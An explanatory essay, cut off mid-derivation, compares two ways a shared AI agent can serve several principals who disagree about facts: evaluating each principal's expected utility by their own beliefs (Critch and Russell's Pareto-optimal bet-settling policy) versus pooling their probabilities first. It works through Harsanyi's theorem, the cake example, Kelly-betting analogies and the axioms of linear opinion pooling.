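# Pooling principals' beliefs before aggregating their utilities

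## One agent, several principals and their different beliefs

Belief pooling lets an agent that serves several people handle their disagreements about the facts. The agent combines their probabilities into a single distribution and uses it to pursue a weighted mixture of what they want. The main alternative evaluates how well each person does using that person's own probabilities. The two methods recommend the same actions when the people agree about the facts, but can recommend very different ones when they disagree.

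A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents, counts individual users, teams, organizations and automated systems with delegated authority as principals. In that protocol, each principal has its own agent, and the agents must reach agreement. Pooling instead concerns principals who share one agent. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest examples such as office software that a team controls, robots that belong to a family, and a security system that several companies or nations run together.

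In this literature, belief comes in degrees. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a degree of belief in rain of 0.8, and a coherent person's degrees of belief in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities are never negative and sum to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard rule for learning, Bayesian updating, in which a person lowers to zero the probability of every possibility that the new evidence excludes and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one again. A guest who gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to a red, a green and a white cake, and then hears that the cake isn't white, moves to two thirds for red and one third for green. The prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before the evidence arrives. Bayesians disagree about which priors are rational. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent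 prior, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading belief evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. On the subjective view, two people can look at the same evidence and hold very different probabilities without either having made a mistake.

Expected utility connects beliefs to choices. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses the example of an umbrella on a day when sun and rain are equally likely. If staying dry without carrying an umbrella is worth 10, staying dry with one is worth 8, and getting soaked is worth 0, then taking the umbrella yields 8 for certain and leaving it yields an expected 5, so taking it is better. The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature,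 which causes some difficulty when an agent has to add one person's utility to another's.

Under the ex ante Pareto principle, if every principal prefers one option to another, by their own beliefs and their own utilities, the agent should prefer it too. "Ex ante" means before the uncertainty resolves. For example, if Alice and Bob would each rather take the coast road, based on their own guesses about the traffic, the car should take it. Most of the difficulty with differing beliefs comes from this principle, even though it looks almost too weak to dispute.

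### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, drew a surprisingly strong conclusion from that principle. In the formal version of Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, there are three assumptions. Every individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, the group (or whoever decides for it) does the same, and the group's ranking obeys the Pareto principle. Then there are positive weights v₁, …, vₙ and a constant b such that the group's utility for any lottery is

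v₁U₁ + v₂U₂ + … + vₙUₙ + b.

So a group that is consistent about risk and respects unanimity has to evaluate its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which also depend on the scale of each person's utilities. Doubling all of one person's utility numbers and halving that person's weight leaves the sum unchanged.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof is simple enough to sketch. One person likes apples, another likes strawberries, and both like bananas best and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a coconut is worth 0 and a banana 1. An apple is then worth some number a to the first person, and a strawberry some number s to the second. On the group's scale, a coconut for each person is worth 0 and a banana for each is worth 1. The group assigns some value x to the outcome in which the first person gets an apple and the second gets a strawberry.

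A fair coin toss can now decide who gets which fruit under two arrangements. In the first, heads gives both people their favoured fruit and tails gives each a coconut. In the second, heads gives the first person the apple and the second person a coconut, while tails gives the first person a coconut and the second person the strawberry. Each person has an even chance of their favoured fruit either way, so both are indifferent between the arrangements, and by the Pareto principle the two are equally good for the group. The first arrangement is worth half of x, and the second is worth half the sum of the group values of "apple and coconut" and "coconut and strawberry", so x equals that sum.

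Each of the two is a fixed multiple of one person's utility. For the first person, an apple for certain is exactly as good as a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. The second person gets a coconut in either case, and so is indifferent. By Pareto again, the group value of "apple and coconut" must be a times v₁, where v₁ is the group value of "banana and coconut". If v₂ is the counterpart of v₁ for the second person, then x = v₁a + v₂s, which is the weighted sum.

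The argument needs a coin that both people think is fair. If the second person is convinced that it will land tails, they will much prefer the second arrangement, in which tails brings the strawberry, and the equality that the proof relies on no longer holds. Harsanyi could ignore this problem because his individuals choose among lotteries with stated odds, as in roulette. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that this presupposes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. They find the assumption rather restrictive, since much political disagreement is between people who all want peace and prosperity but differ widely on how to get them.

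The same assumption shows up in the algebra. Take two possible states of the world, red and green, and an option that leads to one outcome in each. If both principals give red the probability p(red), the weighted sum of their expected utilities is

v₁[p(red)U₁(red) + p(green)U₁(green)] + v₂[p(red)U₂(red) + p(green)U₂(green)],

where U₁(red) is short for the first principal's utility from whatever the option yields if the state is red. The probabilities are common factors, so the terms regroup by state:

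p(red)[v₁U₁(red) + v₂U₂(red)] + p(green)[v₁U₁(green) + v₂U₂(green)].

This is the expected value of a single combined utility under the shared probabilities. If the first principal has probabilities p₁ and the second has different probabilities p₂, there is no common factor to take out, so the regrouping fails.

### Two objective functions

Once beliefs differ, then, the two sides of that equation become two different instructions. Write Eᵢ for an expectation under principal i's own probabilities. The own-beliefs agent keeps the first form and maximizes

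Σᵢ vᵢ Eᵢ[Uᵢ].

The pooled agent keeps the second. It needs one distribution p for everybody, and it maximizes

E_p[Σᵢ vᵢ Uᵢ].

The utility weights vᵢ determine how much each principal's utility counts in the sum. The pooled agent also has belief weights wᵢ, which determine how much each principal's probabilities count in the combined prior p. The two sets of weights can differ. For example, a care robot might give most of the utility weight to the patient and most of the belief weight on medical questions to the doctor.

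The case for the own-beliefs agent is that its principals would choose it. Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better for one principal without doing worse for another, where each principal's own beliefs settle what counts as better. They show that the Pareto-optimal policies are those that maximize the first expression for some choice of non-negative weights. (They write w for the utility weights.)

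Gilboa and colleagues trace the idea of a pooled agent to Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 considered a decision maker with a panel of experts, each supplying both utilities and probabilities. Raiffa noticed that every expert might prefer option a to option b even though the averaged utilities and averaged probabilities favoured b. He thought the decision maker should follow the averages.

Gilboa and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Two gentlemen consider a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, and each is at least 85% sure of winning. At 85% the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 for each of them, so both want to fight, and an own-beliefs agent with equal utility weights would let them. A pooled agent with the same weights would refuse, because the utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, whatever the value of p. Philosophers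 and economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because the men agree on the duel only when their opposed beliefs offset their opposed wishes. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society shouldn't take the men's agreement as its reason for allowing the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

In general, an agent cannot reason from one prior and also honour every unanimous preference of its principals. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves a version of this impossibility for a broad class of preferences, including those of people who are unsure of their own probabilities. If the principals' utilities are diverse enough and there is no distribution that all of them find most plausible, the agent must give at least one of them no weight. Even a slight difference in their most plausible beliefs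 can be enough to force this.

### The cake case

Critch and Russell's own example is small enough to work through by hand. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and a robot they share will either give all of it to one of them or cut it in half for them to share. Each person's utility depends only on how much cake they get, not on its colour.

| Allotment | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
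| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |

Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one, so both are somewhat averse to risk. Each would take a certain half over a fair coin toss for the whole, which has an expected utility of 15. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green, and Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

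Alice and Bob must agree on the robot's policy before it sees the cake, but the robot sees the cake before it acts. A policy assigns an allotment to each colour, so three allotments and two colours give nine deterministic policies. The robot has no relevant uncertainty left when it cuts the cake, so Alice and Bob's disagreement about colour affects only which policy they would approve in advance.

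Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's probabilities, and that each has already taken the other's opinion into account as far as they wish to. They reasonably call this assumption critical, since in ordinary life a person who is 90% sure of red and meets someone equally sure of green has some reason to wonder what the other has seen.

Two people who still disagree after that can bet. If their bets follow their beliefs, Alice should be willing to pay up to $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the cake is red, and Bob should be willing to sell it for anything over $10. At $50, each expects to gain $40, even though the bet creates no money and one of them will lose. The bet also makes the colour of the cake matter to them, which it didn't before. An agent that calculates each principal's expected utility from that principal's own beliefs will build such bets into its policy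 wherever its principals disagree, with cake as the stakes instead of dollars, even if nobody asked for a bet. An agent that pools the principals' beliefs first uses a single probability for the colour, so it has no disagreement on which to base a bet.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much authority people should have over questions of fact. Mongin and Pivato report a classic objection that the ex ante Pareto principle extends people's sovereignty from their values, which are neither correct nor incorrect, to their factual judgements, which evidence can show to be wrong. This objection favours the pooled agent. But the pooled agent still needs probabilities, and an equal average of Alice's and Bob's puts the chance of a red cake at 50%, which both think is badly wrong. This leaves open whether pooling removes the bets among principals only by taking away their say over what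 is true.

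## What the agent does when each principal keeps their own beliefs

With equal utility weights, an own-beliefs agent gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each is 90% sure of getting the cake, so each values this policy at 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for an even split. Three papers explain why the agent acts this way and what it does in longer tasks. Critch (2017) proved the main theorem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Critch and Russell restated it in terms of principals who share an agent. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tried it out in a small simulated world in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

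All three model each principal's view of the task as a separate partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it sees only in part. Each process specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the possible observations and their probabilities in each state, the number of steps, and a utility for every possible sequence of states. Alice's problem and Bob's must have the same actions, observations and number of steps so that one policy can run in both, but everything else can differ. In Critch's original cake case, for example, Alice and Bob disagree about the tint that the robot's sensors will give the cake.

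The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob still disagree after hearing each other out, and that their beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's beliefs, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Critch grants that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't. Alice should then treat Bob's beliefs as information, and she might offer him more say over the agent in return for access to that information. There is dispute over whether reasonable people who have shared everything can still disagree.

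### The nine policies

The table lists what each principal expects from each of the robot's nine deterministic policies.

| If the cake is red | If it is green | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole to Alice | Whole to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Whole to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Whole to Alice | Whole to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Half each | Whole to Alice | 21 | 2 |
| Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |
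| Half each | Whole to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| Whole to Bob | Whole to Alice | 3 | 3 |
| Whole to Bob | Half each | 2 | 21 |
| Whole to Bob | Whole to Bob | 0 | 30 |

Each row is a point on a graph with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The robot can also choose a policy at random before it starts and then stick with it. Each principal values such a mixture at the weighted average of its policies' values, so the achievable pairs fill a polygon spanning the nine points. On the polygon's upper-right edge, neither person can gain unless the other loses. The corners of that edge are (30, 0), (29, 18), (27, 27), (18, 29) and (0, 30). The even split, at (20, 20), lies well inside the polygon.

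Because the polygon has no dents, every point on the outer edge has a straight line that touches the polygon there without cutting into it. The slope of that line corresponds to a pair of utility weights v₁ and v₂, which sum to one, and the point maximizes v₁ times Alice's expected utility plus v₂ times Bob's. Critch and Russell call the general version of this the Polytope Lemma. It is why the search for a Pareto-optimal policy comes down to a choice of weights. (A weight of zero is a borderline case, because the agent could then break ties in a way that hurts the ignored principal and helps nobody.)

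The winner-takes-all policy maximizes the weighted sum for any v₁ from 2/11 to 9/11 (roughly 0.18 to 0.82). With more lopsided weights, the robot gives the favoured person some cake even if they lose. At v₁ = 0.9, for instance, Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and half if it is green.

Now suppose the robot looks at the cake first and then maximizes r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's, with the same r for both colours. Giving everything to Alice scores 30r, giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and cutting the cake in half scores 20 whatever r is. If r is between one third and two thirds, the robot always cuts the cake in half. If r is higher, Alice always gets the whole cake, and if r is lower, Bob does. The colour doesn't appear in any of these scores, so it can't affect the choice unless two allotments tie.

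At r = 2/3, giving Alice the whole cake scores the same as cutting it in half, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them. If it gives Alice the whole cake on red and half on green, the policy is worth 29 to her but only 18 to Bob. Critch and Russell check every value of r and show that either Alice or Bob always expects less than 27. So no fixed-weight sum reproduces the winner-takes-all policy, and the weights have to depend on what the robot sees.

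### A coin that decides whose model is true

To find out how the weights must change, Critch invents a decision problem for a single agent. A weighted coin first picks Alice with probability v₁ or Bob with probability v₂. The world then works the way the chosen principal believes, and the agent's utility is that principal's. The agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about who was picked.

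A policy's expected utility in this invented problem is the chance of Alice's side times what Alice expects from the policy, plus the chance of Bob's side times what Bob expects from it:

v₁E₁[U₁] + v₂E₂[U₂].

This is what the own-beliefs agent maximizes. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob if and only if, for some choice of weights, it is the best policy for one ordinary agent that faces the coin problem. The construction is useful because it lets us apply all the well-understood theory of a single agent with a single prior.

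The piece of that theory that matters here is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality: a plan is optimal only if, after every history that can arise, the rest of the plan is optimal from there on. Suppose the agent has taken some actions a and made some observations o. What it can still expect to achieve with a next action x is

P(Alice's side | o, a) · E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] + P(Bob's side | o, a) · E₂[U₂ | o, a, x].

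By Bayes' rule, the probability of Alice's side is now proportional to v₁ times the probability that Alice gave to those observations, and likewise for Bob. Substituting these in gives the Pareto-optimal control theorem, which is Theorem 3 in Critch and Russell's version. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some fixed starting weights, the agent chooses at each step the action x that maximizes

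v₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] + v₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | o, a, x].

P₁(o | a) is the probability, under Alice's model, of observing o if the agent does a. The agent's actions count as interventions, not evidence, so neither principal gets credit for guessing what the agent would do. Both expectations assume that the agent will keep following the same policy, so the calculation runs backwards from the last step to the first.

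The agent thus judges Alice's prospects by Alice's beliefs, updated on everything that the agent has seen, and Bob's by Bob's. It also changes how much each of them counts. The ratio of Alice's priority to Bob's is

(v₁ / v₂) × (P₁(o | a) / P₂(o | a)),

so an observation that Alice thought twice as likely as Bob did doubles her priority relative to his.

In the cake case with equal starting weights, red multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the priorities become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, an even split scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.1 × 30 = 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the two had been only 60% sure of their colours, then after red the whole cake for Alice would have scored 18 and an even split 20, and the robot would have cut the cake in half. Although any disagreement shifts the priorities, the robot acts differently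 only if the disagreement is large enough.

If the principals agree on all the probabilities, P₁(o | a) and P₂(o | a) are equal at every step, so the ratio of the weights never changes and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

### One Bayesian with two utilities

Like a pooled agent, the own-beliefs agent has a single prior, a mixture in which Alice's model is true with probability v₁ and Bob's with probability v₂. It updates this prior by Bayes' rule. Its forecast of the next observation is an average of Alice's and Bob's forecasts, weighted by their current priorities. From its forecasts alone, an observer could not distinguish it from an ordinary Bayesian with two hypotheses.

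In the coin problem, the agent oddly ties each person's utility to that person's model. It gives no probability to the possibility that Alice is right about the world and Bob's wishes should still count, so evidence for Alice's model also becomes a reason to give Alice what she wants. A pooled agent can come to believe Alice about the cake's colour and still keep both people's utilities at their original weights.

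Critch calls the coin a fiction that implies a correlation between "is" and "ought", and says people often regard mixing the two as a "type error", a programming term for using one kind of thing where another belongs. Critch also speculates that someone who acted on a mixture of several outlooks in roughly this way might experience the shift towards one utility function as discovering an answer to a moral question.

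The units of utility give another reason not to take the coin literally. As in Harsanyi's sum, doubling all of Alice's utility numbers doesn't change the policy if we also halve her weight relative to Bob's. Equal weights then become one third for Alice and two thirds for Bob. The "probability" that Alice's model is true has fallen from a half to a third, so it can't be anyone's considered opinion of how likely she is to be right.

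### Settling bets over many steps

Critch reads the theorem as describing a machine that settles bets. The machine's policy isn't Pareto-optimal if Alice and Bob could still make a bet they would both like, with the machine's priorities as the stakes. In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. With equal starting weights, Alice's priority rises to about 82% if they do appear (0.9 against 0.2) and falls to about 11% if they don't (0.1 against 0.8). Alice and Bob each expect, by their own probabilities, to end up with about 75% of the priority on average, so both have reason to agree to this policy, even though they can't both be right.

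The agent rewards Alice or Bob only for having assigned more probability than the other to what it actually observes. Alice therefore gains nothing from being right about something the agent never observes, or about something Bob predicted equally well.

Desai and colleagues observed these shifts accumulate in a modified version of FrozenLake, a grid world in which an agent walks towards a goal. The agent could always see where it was. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The researchers approximated the agent's policy using a sample of 331 possible divisions of its belief between the two models.

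In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off for goal 2, but by the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards goal 1. Principal 1 had given those eight successes a probability of 1, and Principal 2 had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of their priorities had shifted in Principal 1's favour by a factor of about six. In the other run the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given that a probability of zero, so their priority fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. With an own-beliefs agent, any principal who gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all priority.

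Desai and colleagues worried that a principal who had lost the bets might want to stop cooperating. They therefore estimated the loser's expected reward at each point of each run by running 100 simulations from every position, assuming the loser's own model was true. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, then dropped sharply. Principal 1's collapsed with the first slip. Critch and Russell suggest that openly settling bets could help people agree on contracts, provided the parties stay willing to honour the contract after the bets have come due.

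In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one referee doubted that people would agree to such a policy, observing that they often seem to prefer a fairer arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them. That seems right, but it is mostly an objection to badly chosen weights. Critch makes much the same point, noting that a policy that serves only one player is also Pareto-optimal, so Pareto optimality isn't an adequate standard by itself.

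Economists had found the same structure in markets about ten years earlier. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied Pareto-optimal ways of dividing consumption among people with different beliefs. They found that people's beliefs and discount rates entirely determine who still consumes in the long run. Beker and Espino (2007), in *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, explain that history matters in such an economy because the ratio of two people's marginal utilities at any future event must be proportional to the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that event. A planner can continue the optimal plan without remembering the whole history by tracking that likelihood ratio, the current state and everyone's current beliefs.

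QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* gives a numerical example in which a planner divides one unit of a good between two people in every period. Both have logarithmic utility, so each person's share equals their current priority. The lecture simulates 10,000 histories of 100 periods each. The first person's average share at the end is 1.000 when their model of the world is true and 0.000 when the second person's model is true. When a fair coin flip determines which of the two models generates the data in each period, neither person is right, but the first person's model is closer to the truth, and their average share at the end is 0.922.

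The same logic applies to a shared AI agent that runs for a long time. If one principal keeps predicting the agent's observations slightly better, that principal eventually gets nearly all of the priority, even if both have the facts wrong. The outcome is milder if the principals learn. Beker and Espino show that when everyone understands how the data arise and nobody has ruled out the truth, the likelihood ratio converges and the betting gradually stops. But whoever won the early bets keeps the winnings, so the final division may differ from the one that people with a shared prior would have reached, even though everyone now believes the same thing.

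### Kelly bets of influence

Gamblers call this pattern of gains and losses Kelly betting. A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of their wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth, which also gives the fastest long-run growth. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) studied a prediction market where everyone bets this way. Traders buy and sell a ticket that pays $1 if some event occurs, and the price at which supply meets demand serves as the market's probability. They proved that this price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Once the outcome is known, each trader's wealth changes by the same factor as Bayes' rule would change the probability of a hypothesis that assigned that trader's probabilities.

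Alice and Bob can check this with $50 each in a market that puts the probability of red at 50%. Under the Kelly formula, someone whose probability p for an outcome is higher than the market's probability m bets (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on it. For Alice that is 0.4/0.5, or 80%, so she bets $40 on red. By the same reasoning, Bob bets $40 on green. If the cake is red, Alice finishes with $90 and Bob with $10, which matches the priorities of 0.9 and 0.1 that the robot assigns after seeing a red cake.

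The match also shows that the own-beliefs agent forecasts well. Beygelzimer and colleagues score forecasts by log loss, which adds up the logarithm of one over the probability given to each actual outcome. Whatever the outcomes, the market's total loss exceeds that of the best trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth, because a trader who beat the market by more would own more money than there is. The same bound applies to the agent. With two principals and equal starting weights, its total loss exceeds the better forecaster's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, no matter how many observations it makes. Any problem with this agent would be in how it acts on behalf of each principal.

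Cautious gamblers often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to betting the full Kelly amount after moving part of the way from one's own belief to the market's. Similar movement by Alice and Bob could change how the robot divides the cake. If each went 60% of the way to their average of 50%, they would hold 66% and 34% for red. Giving Alice all of a red cake would then score 0.66 × 30 = 19.8, just below the 20 for an even split, so the robot would cut the cake in half. The winner-takes-all policy therefore depends heavily on the assumption that Alice and Bob have already taken each other's beliefs into account.

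In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, the AI researcher Abram Demski connects Kelly betting to Critch's theorem and finds the connection puzzling. Kelly betting makes sense for someone whose utility is logarithmic in whatever they stake. But the principals stake influence over the agent, and more influence often does nothing for them. In the cake case, the robot cuts the cake in half whether a principal's weight is 40% or 60%, but crossing two thirds changes the division. A selfish bettor would ignore small bets and concentrate on those tipping points. The weights follow the Kelly formula regardless, and Demski concludes that the principals make these bets for the good of the whole group.

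A commenter replied that ordinary selfish improvements explain all of it. If a whole cake stays worth 30 and the value of half a cake rises from 20, Alice and Bob both prefer the winner-takes-all policy until half a cake is worth 27, and both prefer to share above that. The robot, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1, also switches at exactly 27. On this account, the 10% weight Bob keeps after a red cake reflects how badly he was willing to do in a case he thought unlikely, rather than influence he still gets to enjoy like money.

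The commenter has the stronger argument. Any starting weight for Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 produces the same policy, so her priority after a red cake could be anywhere from 67% to 98% without changing who eats what. The theorem requires only that some set of weights, updated in this way, describes what the agent does. Alice and Bob don't have to want the bets over influence for their own sake. They agree to the policy, which each prefers to an even split because each expects to get more cake.

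## Averaging the principals' probabilities

A pooled agent needs a rule for turning its principals' probabilities into one prior, and the simplest rule is a weighted average. If principal i gives a state s the probability pᵢ(s) and has belief weight wᵢ, the linear pool gives that state

p(s) = w₁p₁(s) + w₂p₂(s) + … + wₙpₙ(s),

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the rule to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. In their example, three climate experts give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a warming of more than one degree Celsius within 20 years, and equal weights yield 0.5.

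Suppose Alice and Bob are now waiting for a cake that may be red, green or white, and that their belief weights are equal.

| | Red | Green | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Linear pool | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

### When the average is the right answer

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, describe a case where averaging is exactly right. A question mentions "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. A claim has a 30% chance of being true on one reading and an 80% chance on the other. If the two readings are equally likely, the chance that the claim is true is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The same calculation works whenever exactly one of several models applies and each model's weight is the chance that it applies.

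Alice and Bob would fit this description if a fair coin flip had determined which of two bakeries was used, one that bakes cakes in Alice's proportions and one in Bob's. Real disagreements seldom fit it, since both people may be wrong. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, suggest a looser reading, in which each prior's weight reflects how well the person combining the priors thinks it represents appropriate beliefs, compared with the others.

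Averaging gives the wrong answer when people have separate evidence. In another of Tammet and colleagues' cases, one model looks at an image and another reads the accompanying text. Both start at even odds on a claim and arrive at 80%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true, each multiplies the odds by four, so together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. The average is still 80%, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. Critch and Russell set this problem aside by assuming that the principals have already taken each other's opinions into account, but it is a serious fault of averaging when they haven't.

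Another defence of averaging doesn't depend on who is right. The quadratic score penalizes a forecast by its squared distance from the truth, where the cake's actual colour counts as 1 and the others as 0. In the original two-colour case, where Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green, an agent that repeats one of their forecasts at random has an expected penalty of 0.82. If it forecasts 50% for each colour instead, the penalty is 0.50, whatever the colour. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove that the linear pool improves on a random pick by the same amount in every outcome, and that no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. The result is specific to the quadratic score, and other scores favour other pools.

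### The axioms

The usual argument for the linear pool starts from two requirements. Under eventwise independence, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the principals give to that event. Under unanimity preservation, if all the principals have the same probabilities, the pool has them too. Dietrich and List credit Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) with the theorem that, when there are three or more states, only linear pools meet both requirements. (The original papers used a slightly different unanimity condition, under which an event that everyone gives zero probability also gets zero in the pool.)

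The requirements are surprisingly restrictive. Taking the median, an obvious alternative to averaging, meets them with two states but not with three. Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob and assigns probabilities of 0.2 to red, 0.7 to green and 0.1 to white. The median for each colour is then 0.2, so the three medians add up to only 0.6. Rescaling them to sum to one makes each a third, but the pooled probability of white then depends on the probabilities people assign to red and green, which violates eventwise independence.

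Alice and Bob's numbers can illustrate the main step of the proof in Wagner (2014), *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*. Suppose they both rule out red and move its probability to green, so that Alice now has 0.8 for green and Bob has 0.2. Their probabilities for white haven't changed, so by eventwise independence the pooled probability of white hasn't changed either. The pooled probabilities of red and green must therefore have the same total as before. Red's is now zero, so the pooled probability of green for (0.8, 0.2) must equal the earlier pooled probability of red for (0.6, 0.1) plus that of green for (0.2, 0.1).

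The same reasoning works for any numbers. It also shows that the rule must treat every colour alike, because moving all of red's probability to green, when green had none, can't change the amount. The rule is therefore a function f with f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y), where X and Y are lists of the principals' probabilities. Any such function that is never negative must multiply each principal's probability by a constant, called a belief weight, and add the results.

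Eventwise independence isn't enough without some unanimity condition. Wagner gives a perverse rule that satisfies eventwise independence. It takes one person's probabilities, subtracts each from one, and divides the results by the number of states minus one. Applied to Alice's probabilities, the rule gives red 0.2 and the other two colours 0.4 each, so the state she thinks most likely gets the lowest probability.

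The theorem also rules out weights that vary by subject, which designers might well want. A care robot that uses a linear pool can't give the doctor's probabilities most of the weight on medical events and the patient's most of the weight on household ones because, as Dietrich and List point out, the resulting probabilities may not sum to 1. If Alice had all the weight on red, half on green and none on white, the three pooled probabilities would be 0.6, 0.15 and 0.8, which sum to 1.55. Deferring to the doctor on medicine alone requires a more complicated rule.

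Averaging can also fail when probabilities must be rounded to multiples of a tenth, since the average of 0.6 and 0.1 is 0.35. Wagner reports a theorem for cases where every probability, including the pooled ones, must come from a fixed finite list like this. With three or more states, a rule that handles each state separately must then either copy the same person every time or return the same distribution whatever anyone believes. Even so, probabilities are somewhat easier to combine than yes-or-no judgments. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* shows that the same kinds of axioms allow only dictatorship when a group combines such judgments.

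### Finer and coarser descriptions

The linear pool's answer doesn't depend on which states the agent distinguishes. If the agent cares only whether the cake is white, it can merge red and green into "coloured". Alice gives this 0.8 and Bob 0.2, so the pool gives it 0.5, which is also the sum of the two colours' separate pooled probabilities, 0.35 and 0.15. The rescaled median lacks this property. With Carol in the group, it gives white a probability of a third when there are three colours but 0.2 when red and green are merged.

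McConway proved that a pooling rule is unaffected by how the events are described if and only if it satisfies eventwise independence. Dietrich and List see this as protection against manipulation, since nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of events. For a shared agent, it means an engineer can split one state into five for convenience without changing the beliefs the agent acts on.

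The price is that the rule ignores information that might matter. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, imagine a man who phones two political scientists to ask whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. He also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The first professor gives New Jersey 85% and is certain that Nixon is human. The second gives New Jersey 90% and is certain that he isn't. From the answers about residence alone, equal weights look sensible, and they yield 87.5%. The other answers are a good reason to ignore the second professor, but a linear pool with fixed weights can't use them. (Kyburg and Pittarelli concede that someone who believes in extraterrestrial celebrities might keep close track of where they live.)

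Dietrich and List add that eventwise independence is much less natural for artificial combinations of events. It's hard to see why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on people's probabilities for that combination and not on their probabilities for snow and for wind. They conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification, as a fair representation of people's opinions, but not an epistemic one, as a way of getting the facts right. This only partly supports using it for a shared agent, which needs a prior that does both.

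### Pooling before or after the evidence

Suppose the agent now learns that the cake isn't white. It has already pooled the probabilities, so it drops white and rescales the rest, which gives red a probability of 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. If Alice and Bob had updated before pooling, Alice's probability for red would have been 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and Bob's 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, for an average of 0.625.

The difference comes from the belief weights. Write E for the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the pooled probability of a state s that is compatible with E becomes

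p(s | E) = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(s) / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(E).

Each pᵢ(s) equals pᵢ(E) × pᵢ(s | E), so

p(s | E) = Σᵢ wᵢ′ pᵢ(s | E), where wᵢ′ = wᵢpᵢ(E) / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(E).

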